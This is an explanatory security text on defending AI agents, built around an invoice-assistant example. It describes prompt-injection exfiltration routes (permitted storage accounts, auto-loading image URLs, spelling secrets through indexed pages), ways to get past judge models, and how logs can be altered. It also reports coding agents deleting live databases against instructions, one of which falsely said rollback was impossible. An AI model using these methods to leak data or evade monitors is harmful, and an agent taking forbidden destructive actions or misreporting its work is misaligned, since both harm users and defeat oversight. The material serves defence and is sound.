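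In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a convincing request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the figure isn't a general success rate. A sandbox that blocked either the file read or the upload would have stopped every attempt.

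### When a permitted destination carries stolen data

The invoice company allows its assistant to connect to a cloud storage service because the company keeps contracts there. An attacker can open an account at the same service. If a hostile email includes the key to that account, the assistant could upload the contracts to the attacker's account while connecting only to permitted destinations.

An outside researcher reported this kind of leak in Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic to function.

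Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain allows every function available on it. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's service and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests are indistinguishable from other customers' requests once they reach Anthropic's servers. The failure was in a proxy Anthropic had written, not in the virtual machine. Anthropic recommends using established components where possible, since attackers have tested them for much longer.

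Each finer control stops one kind of leak and leaves others:

| Limit | What it stops | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| By destination | Uploads to the attacker's own site | Uploads to the attacker's account on a permitted site |
| By account | Uploads to a stranger's account | Anything the company's own account can share publicly |
| By request type | Ordinary uploads | Data written into the address of a page |
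| By exact web address | Data in a newly made address | Messages spelled out with existing addresses |
| By size | Theft in bulk | Passwords and account numbers |

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the third kind of limit, which developers can set for Codex. They can allow only the request types that normally fetch information, such as GET, and block those that submit it, such as POST. The page also includes a preset list of sites for downloading software. One of them is GitHub, where anyone can open an account, and a limit by account is more useful for such sites. The web version of Claude Code sends requests from git, the standard tool for sharing code, through a proxy that checks the destination and branch before attaching the real credential.

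### Links and images that load automatically

When a chat program displays an image from the web, it sends the image's full address to the site that hosts it. An injected instruction can make a model write an image address that ends with a private fact, and the site's log will record that fact without the user clicking anything. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an image this way.

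OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many respectable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can begin at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A short list also produces so many warnings that users learn to ignore them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. The agent can automatically load any address the crawler has already seen on the public web. Otherwise, the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning.

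Suppose an attacker sends an email instructing the invoice assistant to open a page whose address ends in Alder's account number. Nobody has published that address, so the check would stop the assistant from loading it automatically. A known page can still have untrustworthy contents, including an injection.

An attacker can also use known pages as an alphabet. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a site with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. An injected instruction tells the agent to visit them in an order that spells out the secret. Each visit to one of n pages conveys at most

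log₂ n bits,

which is about 5.2 bits for 36 pages and 10 bits for 1,024. An eight-digit account number contains about 26.6 bits, so three visits to a site with 1,024 pages would be enough. Embrace The Red suggests caching pages or refusing repeat visits within a session, which would make the method harder to use but would still let some information out. It nevertheless considers OpenAI's check a significant improvement.

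A check in the assistant doesn't cover other programs that open links. Slack and Telegram fetch a link as soon as it appears in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that if the assistant posts its answers there, the preview can leak the data before anyone clicks. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, notes that a program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

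The invoice company also can't enforce outbound network limits on an agent that runs on somebody else's servers. The Record reports an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research in which an email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address and send them to an attacker's site. The agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so it left no trace on the customer's network. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but customers who use a hosted agent still depend on the provider's controls.

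### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes four failures that recurred in the agents it managed to exploit:

| Failure | What the testers could do | Recommended control |
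|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use the agent | Use another employee's credentials, and often copy them | Admit only named users, and give the agent no more access than the user has |
| The agent's tools could run any code | Run their own programs on its computer | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them |
| No egress control | Send data out and connect directly to the agent's computer | Block everything except the few destinations the task needs |
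| Secrets stored in plain text | Find tokens in files, command histories and environment variables | Keep lasting secrets out of reach, and issue short-lived tokens |

Many teams had relied on a system prompt that forbade risky behaviour or on a second model that judged commands. The testers often got past both by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent. The second model also tends to approve commands that run a project's tests or install a package, because programmers use them routinely, but these commands can run any code an attacker has put in the project or the package.

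Two controls worked much better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were considerably harder to attack. Outbound network limits forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. But some agents still revealed secrets in the chat, which was a permitted channel, after a series of gradually bolder requests. NVIDIA therefore advises keeping secrets out of both the prompt and the sandbox. NVIDIA doesn't give success rates, so the findings show which mistakes recur but not how common they are.

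Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes findings from the same month by the security firm Novee, which tested coding agents in automated build pipelines. Steps that the system permitted individually, such as running a harmless-looking command and publishing its output, could together leak secrets.

### Protecting a model's weights from theft

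The same controls matter to AI developers, whose most valuable files are often their models' weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to withstand:

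| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Irregular, a co-author's company, writes in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report identified 38 distinct attack methods. A developer with excellent network security could therefore still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

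In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's report on these protections describes a two-person rule for access to the model's weights. An employee must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and have a second person approve the request when it is made. Access expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person's approval, though a careless colleague might give it.

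Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control more experimental than the others. The limit exploits the size of the weights, because

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

For one terabyte (10¹² bytes) of weights and a one-kilobyte file of passwords, this gives:

| Outbound limit | Weights | Passwords |
|---|---|---|
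| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.008 milliseconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.8 milliseconds |

Nine days may be long enough for defenders to notice the unusual traffic and block it. The limit has to apply to all routes combined, since ten routes at 10 megabits per second each would cut the time to about 22 hours. A thief who first stored each weight in half as many bits would halve the time. The limit also can't be lower than the traffic the model needs to answer its users.

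Anthropic described its first limits as "preliminary" and expected to lower them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. Setting the limits had also required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had already proved useful. The company said it might eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

ASL-3 covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It doesn't require Anthropic to be secure against state operations aimed specifically at the company, or against insiders who have such access or can request it, though the two-person rule makes theft harder for those insiders. RAND's third level does include insider threats.

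Later work has addressed some of the remaining problems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, begins to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements for data centres. A second RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Bandwidth limits give this knowledge little protection, since a valuable idea may fit in one email.

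### What confidential computing adds

Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only until a server loads them, because the server needs the unencrypted numbers to run the model. Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use. Special hardware isolates part of the machine, so that even the server's own administrator can't read what is in its memory. The process works roughly like this:

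1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and leaves the key with a separate key service.
2. A server starts the model-serving software in the protected area, and the chip computes a hash of that software.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. It releases the key only if they match.
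5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

A model signature lets a user detect changes to the weights but does not hide the weights. Confidential computing hides them from a cloud provider's staff and from an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server. Both the graphics chips that do most of the calculation and the data passing between them and the main processor need the same protection.

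Some insiders can still get around it. An employee who controls the list of approved software could add a version that sends the weights to a stranger, and the chip would produce a valid attestation for that version. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve every change to the list. The key service needs similar protection.

Approved software can also have bugs, which a hash check does not detect. An attacker who exploits one can reach the unencrypted weights inside the protected area, and only the outbound limits then prevent the attacker from sending them out. The hardware can have flaws too. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted protected keys by attaching equipment to the memory, so a data centre still needs locks and guards.

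The invoice company could use confidential computing to hide its contracts from the cloud provider that runs its assistant. The assistant would still read suppliers' emails inside the protected area, and a hostile email could mislead it just as easily.

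## Human approval and limits on delegation, 2025 to 2026

Even a well-isolated invoice assistant must be able to affect payments, so the company has to decide which actions the assistant may take alone and which need a person's approval. Two rules published in 2025 help with that decision. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people in recent studies often approved requests they should have refused.

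### The three-property warning and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email, relied on this combination. Vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route by which the data leaves, but people who combine tools from different sources create new routes that no single vendor can close. GitHub's MCP server provided all three capabilities in a single tool, because it could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

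Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent must not work alone. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

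Property C is broader than Willison's third property, which matters for payments. Suppose the invoice assistant can read emails and contracts and pay registered suppliers, but can't send messages. Willison's warning is about data theft, so this assistant might seem to pass. It fails Meta's test because a payment changes something. (It could fail Willison's too, if the payment has a reference field in which the assistant could write Alder's prices for Birch to read.)

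The company could remove any one of the three properties:

| Property removed | What the assistant would do | What staff would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Work only from invoice details that staff have checked | Open and check the emails |
| B | Sort incoming mail without access to contracts or the bank | Check the invoices and pay them |
| C | Read everything and prepare a list of payments | Approve the list |

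The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness. Meta treats human confirmation as a way to control property C. In its example, a travel assistant asks before making a reservation or paying a deposit.

### Harm from only two properties

In his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and manages delivery slots could obey a hostile email and cancel every delivery. Under Meta's rule, the company using this agent could call it safe or unsafe depending on whether it considers the delivery calendar a sensitive system.

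The other pairs can cause harm too. An agent that reads untrusted emails and private contracts can give the clerk a false summary. An agent with no untrusted input can misunderstand its user, as when one of Anthropic's agents misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or misleading answers. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, intended to prevent the worst results of prompt injection.

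### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were more cautious in their guidance of May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping steps that add little value.

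The guidance has several rules on approval:

- Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
- A person approves every high-impact action before it happens. Approval points belong wherever a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- Any request to delete logs waits in quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved it.
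- The organisation rates actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and assigns responsibility for errors.

An agent that did only low-risk work would have no high-impact actions to approve, so these rules make more sense as a backstop to the limit on tasks. This fits with the agencies' wish for controls that stop a low-risk agent from moving into riskier work by itself. On this reading, the invoice assistant could sort incoming bills and flag missing details, while staff checked the confidential contracts and made the payments.

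The guidance also suggests having several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and having a person agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, because one malicious email might fool them all.

### What strict limits cost

The agencies openly put containing risk ahead of efficiency, which gives up much of what companies want from agents. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, gives invoices as an example of private data and supplier documents as an example of untrusted input, so ordinary accounting work already has two of the three properties. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as background jobs in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective".

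Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among the company's business customers, programmers who let a classifier approve actions produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than others. Those who chose this mode may have been more productive anyway. Strict limits can also lead people to bypass them, as at the payroll company Gusto, where constant prompts were pushing engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

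If a clerk approves a list of payments each afternoon, the invoice assistant still saves the time spent reading and matching invoices. It is less useful if urgent bills arrive overnight, when nobody is there to approve them.

### An approval for one exact payment

Approval protects the company only if the clerk knows what will happen and the assistant can't forge the clerk's answer. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a test in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Someone who didn't own the agent had requested the reset and then confirmed it in the same chat. European payment rules offer a better model. The code that authorises a payment is tied to the amount and payee shown on the payer's screen, and changing either invalidates the code.

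A similar process for the invoice assistant would have five steps:

1. The external policy decides that this payment needs approval.
2. A program that the assistant can't alter stores the exact payment and builds the approval screen from it.
3. The clerk approves on a phone, which signs a hash of the stored payment.
4. The program makes that payment and no other. If the assistant changes any detail, it has to ask again.
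5. The approval works once and expires after, say, ten minutes.

The screen would also show where each value came from:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Birch | The clerk's request |
| Account | Birch's registered account, unchanged for a year | Supplier register |
| Amount | $900 | Birch's email, within the contract limit of $1,000 |

For large payments, the company could add a two-person rule like the one Anthropic uses for model weights. The second person should approve through a separate account and check the original invoice instead of the assistant's summary.

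To test the effect of the screen, Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers. In one case, an agent asked to email a report to a user's manager secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they saw a screen generated from the actual email. Across all the attacks, the trusted screen raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often a clerk would notice an attack.

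Many existing products lack these protections. The researchers audited ten software frameworks for running agents. An action could change after approval in four of the eight frameworks where they could test for this. None of the seven they tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. Their own design set limits, but flooding still worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

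### When only the last step looks harmless

Even an accurate approval screen can omit something important that happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

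The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
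| The same facts, with a statement linking earlier steps to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Only 20 people used each of the last two screens, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Reviewers may do worse in practice, because half the requests in the study were harmful and people become less watchful when harmful requests are rare.

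Hossain and colleagues also let the provenance software, which traced each file's origins, block actions without human approval. With one agent, this cut harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A company could therefore let code block clear violations and ask a person to review only the cases where the record is incomplete.

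### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they examine whole plans more carefully than single commands.

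Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default.

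Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve or deny every action allowed these overreaching actions 40.3% of the time. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, and the figure falls to about 32% after excluding a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone approved.

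Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but more of the seven actions went ahead (60.4%). They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. They felt no less in control than the other groups. The comparison is less certain because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

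Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

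### An illustration: one missed action every 62 days

Suppose a company's agents produce 200 approval prompts a day, one prompt in 5,000 is for a harmful action, and the reviewer misses 40% of the harmful ones. The average time between missed harmful actions is

1 ÷ (200 × 1/5,000 × 0.4) ≈ 62 days.

The prompt numbers are invented, but the 40% is close to Yan's result. Other miss rates from these studies would give different intervals:

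| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | 29 days |
| The reviewer in this illustration | 40% | 62 days |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the best screen | 24.2% | 103 days |
| Anthropic's classifier, on the testers' commands | 11% | 227 days |

The studies used different tasks, so the table shows how much the miss rate matters but doesn't rank the reviewers. Adding a second reviewer who also missed 40% would extend the 62 days to 156 if their mistakes were independent. If both relied on the same misleading summary, the second might catch nothing the first missed.

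Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, which would reduce 200 prompts a day to 32. If all the removed prompts were for harmless actions, the reviewer would still see the same number of harmful ones. The interval between missed harmful actions would stay at 62 days unless the reviewer became more attentive. If the reviewer missed 10% of harmful actions, for example, the interval would increase to 250 days.

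### Letting a classifier approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, which is a model-level defence. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can argue with it directly. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those actions. Anthropic published these error rates:

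| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. A company might prefer the stricter setting for payments, where a false alarm takes a clerk a minute and a miss could cost thousands of dollars. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

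Results from outside tests vary widely. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another test with a miss rate as high as 81%, in which 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. The requests in that test were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. Anthropic's design lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because programmers can review and undo them later.

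According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The invoice company could divide the work the same way, with a classifier checking the assistant's routine scripts and a clerk approving any payment over the limit.

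## Logs, incident response and rollback, 2025 to 2026

Some harmful actions will get past both the classifier and the clerk. The invoice company can find out what the assistant did and repair the damage only if it already has good records and backups.

### What a log should record

A chat transcript contains the model's words, but an investigator also needs to know what the tools did and who authorised it. The record of a payment to Cedar, another supplier, might look like this:

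| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and task | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14, task 318 |
| User | The clerk, signed in with a passkey |
| Software | Invoice assistant 2.4, model version 7, policy version 12 |
| Sources read | Cedar's email of 3 March, its contract and its register entry, with a hash of each |
| Tool call | Pay $1,400 to Cedar's registered account |
| Policy decision | Ask, because the amount is over $1,000 |
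| Approval | The clerk, by phone at 10:02:09, for this account and amount |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment, reference B-5531 |

The task number should also appear in the logs of the authorisation server and the payment service, so an investigator can match the entries. If someone later finds a flaw in policy version 12, the company can search for every payment made under that version.

The Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires a log to include the agent, the user, the tool, the authorisation decision and a shared identifier. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum list omits arguments such as the recipient. A log with only these fields would show that the assistant made a payment, but not whom it paid.

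### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

If the assistant can edit its own log, so can an attacker who controls it. The log therefore belongs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that keeps such a log and links its entries in a hash chain. In general, the hash of entry i also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

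Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

A hash chain doesn't show that a log entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed hash-chain verification. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a popular harness, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

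Reading a log is an unreliable way to tell whether it has been altered. In one study, people and models were shown 115 logs and altered copies of them separately, with one item changed in each copy. People flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while another caught 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the originals. In a separate set of runs, comparing logs with a ledger kept outside the harness worked much better, catching 64 of 66 alterations and flagging none of 84 unaltered logs.

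Zhao proves a related limit on logs written only by the agent and its operators. Such a log can never establish that a person approved every payment, because it would look the same if its writers had left out an unapproved one. The invoice company can compare the log with its bank statement, which is an independent record, every evening and investigate any payment that appears in only one of them.

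### Secrets and personal data in logs

A detailed log is also a target for thieves. The harness should remove passwords and tokens before it writes an entry, and can store a document's hash instead of its text. Plain hashes don't protect short values, since a thief could hash all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

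The log also contains suppliers' personal details and a history of the clerk's work, so the company needs to limit who may read it and how long it is kept. Kodathala's design encrypts sensitive contents. To erase a person's data, the system clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the hash chain remains unbroken.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, includes conventions for AI systems. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that each model or tool call becomes a "span", a timed record with standard fields. A shared trace number can link the agent's spans to those of an MCP server.

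By default, the spans omit prompts and replies. Developers can add them to the span, where anyone with access to the trace can read them, or store them separately under stricter access rules and record only a link in the span. The conventions recommend separate storage for sensitive data. The default protects privacy but leaves an investigator with little evidence of what the agent read. Greptime's walkthrough shows no standard field for a policy decision or an approval, so the invoice company would have to add its own. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has "Development" status, so field names may change.

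### What monitoring can detect

A monitor reads the log as it grows and raises an alert when something looks wrong. For the invoice assistant, it could look for:

- a connection to a new destination or a first payment to an account;
- an unusual sequence, such as reading a contract and then uploading a file;
- repeated denials, which may mean that an attacker is testing the payment policy.

All of these can have innocent causes, such as a new supplier. An attacker can also avoid them by staying close to the agent's usual behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools tuned to normal activity may miss an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity.

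*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested an approval rule on 2,158 recorded agent runs. The rule requires approval before an agent uses a tool that could send data out, if the agent has already read data in that session. It would have interrupted the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have interrupted 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the two rules would have required approval about equally often (1,904 and 1,895 times). But all 11 extra detections came from treating web page loads as possible leaks, and the attacks were not designed to evade the rule.

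That rule pauses an action before it happens. An alert afterwards may be too late. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of existing defence to 45 risky workflows. The defences stopped 14 harmful actions beforehand, missed 26 and detected five only after they took effect.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted data from the live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

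In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, so an alert would have reached staff after the data was gone.

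The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token that PocketOS hadn't realised could do so. The Verge cautions that some details come from the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong.

| | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
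|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Make no changes | Run no destructive commands unless asked |
| Permissions | The agent could change the live database | A token the agent found could delete live storage |
| Backups | A rollback restored the data | The backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it |

The PocketOS instructions come from Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway required no confirmation for the deletion. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Early reports described the data as lost, but The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually recovered it.

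Written instructions failed in both cases. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a backup in a separate account that the token couldn't reach would have made recovery much easier.

### What to do after a breach

If the invoice company discovers that a hostile email has influenced its assistant, it should respond in this order:

1. Stop the assistant from outside, by blocking its tool calls. A compromised agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. The company should also cancel queued payments and scheduled jobs, but keep the sandbox as evidence.
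2. Revoke its credentials, including refresh tokens and any key it could have read. A single missed key can let the intruder back in, as happened in March 2026 to Trivy, a security scanner whose compromise then led to LiteLLM's.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the logs, memory, prompts and sandbox files to storage that the assistant can't reach, record their hashes and suspend automatic deletion.
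4. Find everything the email may have influenced.
5. Restore the affected data and software, and correct any false information that people received.
6. Test before restarting. Staff repeat the attack in a test environment, then check that ordinary invoices still work. They can let the assistant read and match invoices before they allow it to make payments again.

The source records make the fourth step possible. If x → y means that x influenced y, and →* means the same over any number of steps, then the items to check are

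affected(email) = { y : email →* y }.

For example, the email may have led to a memory note, which influenced two payments and a report to a director. The note, both payments and the report all need checking, though some may be harmless because a model can read a source without using it.

### What can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. These are three outcomes for the invoice company:

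| Harm | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes a private spreadsheet | Can be undone | Restore the saved copy |
| It pays Birch twice | Can be compensated | Ask Birch for a refund |
| It emails Alder's prices to Birch | Cannot be reversed | Tell Alder and limit further sharing |

Whether the company can recover a payment can depend on who received it. Birch will probably return a duplicate payment, but a thief won't, so the company shouldn't assume that it can always get the money back. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible and recommends that a rollback screen clearly mark effects that a rollback can't undo.

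Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 MCP tools in their most severe class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. Such ratings could help a company follow the Five Eyes advice to rate actions by reversibility, but they are provisional. A reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings and rated 67 tools higher.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that services report whether an agent can undo each request, and until when. If one request depends on several services, the earliest deadline applies. For example, if a hotel allows cancellation for a day and an airline for an hour, the agent can undo the whole booking only within the first hour. Such features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

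### Restoring each part

A rollback can also destroy good work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after someone else had edited it, they erased the later edits. A method that compared the saved, changed and current versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. If the invoice company restored Monday's supplier register on Wednesday, it would lose any genuine changes made on Tuesday unless it reapplied them.

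| Part | What to keep | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Snapshots in an account the agent can't reach, and a log of later changes | Restoring removes genuine changes made since |
| Retrieval index | Dated versions and the source of every chunk | An old version brings back deleted documents and outdated permissions |
| Memory | Earlier versions and each note's sources | Hostile text survives in summaries of a deleted note |
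| Model | Signed weights with the matching harness, prompts and policies | An old version has the same flaw or an older one |

*Always-On Agents* warns that restoring memory can also revive a permission the agent has already used. If the invoice assistant recovers Monday's approval to pay Birch but not the record of the payment, it may pay again. The payment service therefore needs to record used approvals outside the assistant's memory.

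Returning to older weights helps only if they predate the problem. If the dishonest clerk's false corrections were in the training data for versions 6 and 7 of the invoice model, rolling back from 7 to 6 would leave the backdoor in place. Even an unpoisoned old model may be easier to attack than a newer one. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, for example, prompt injections succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against the later Fable 5.1. An old harness may also contain security bugs that its developer has since fixed.

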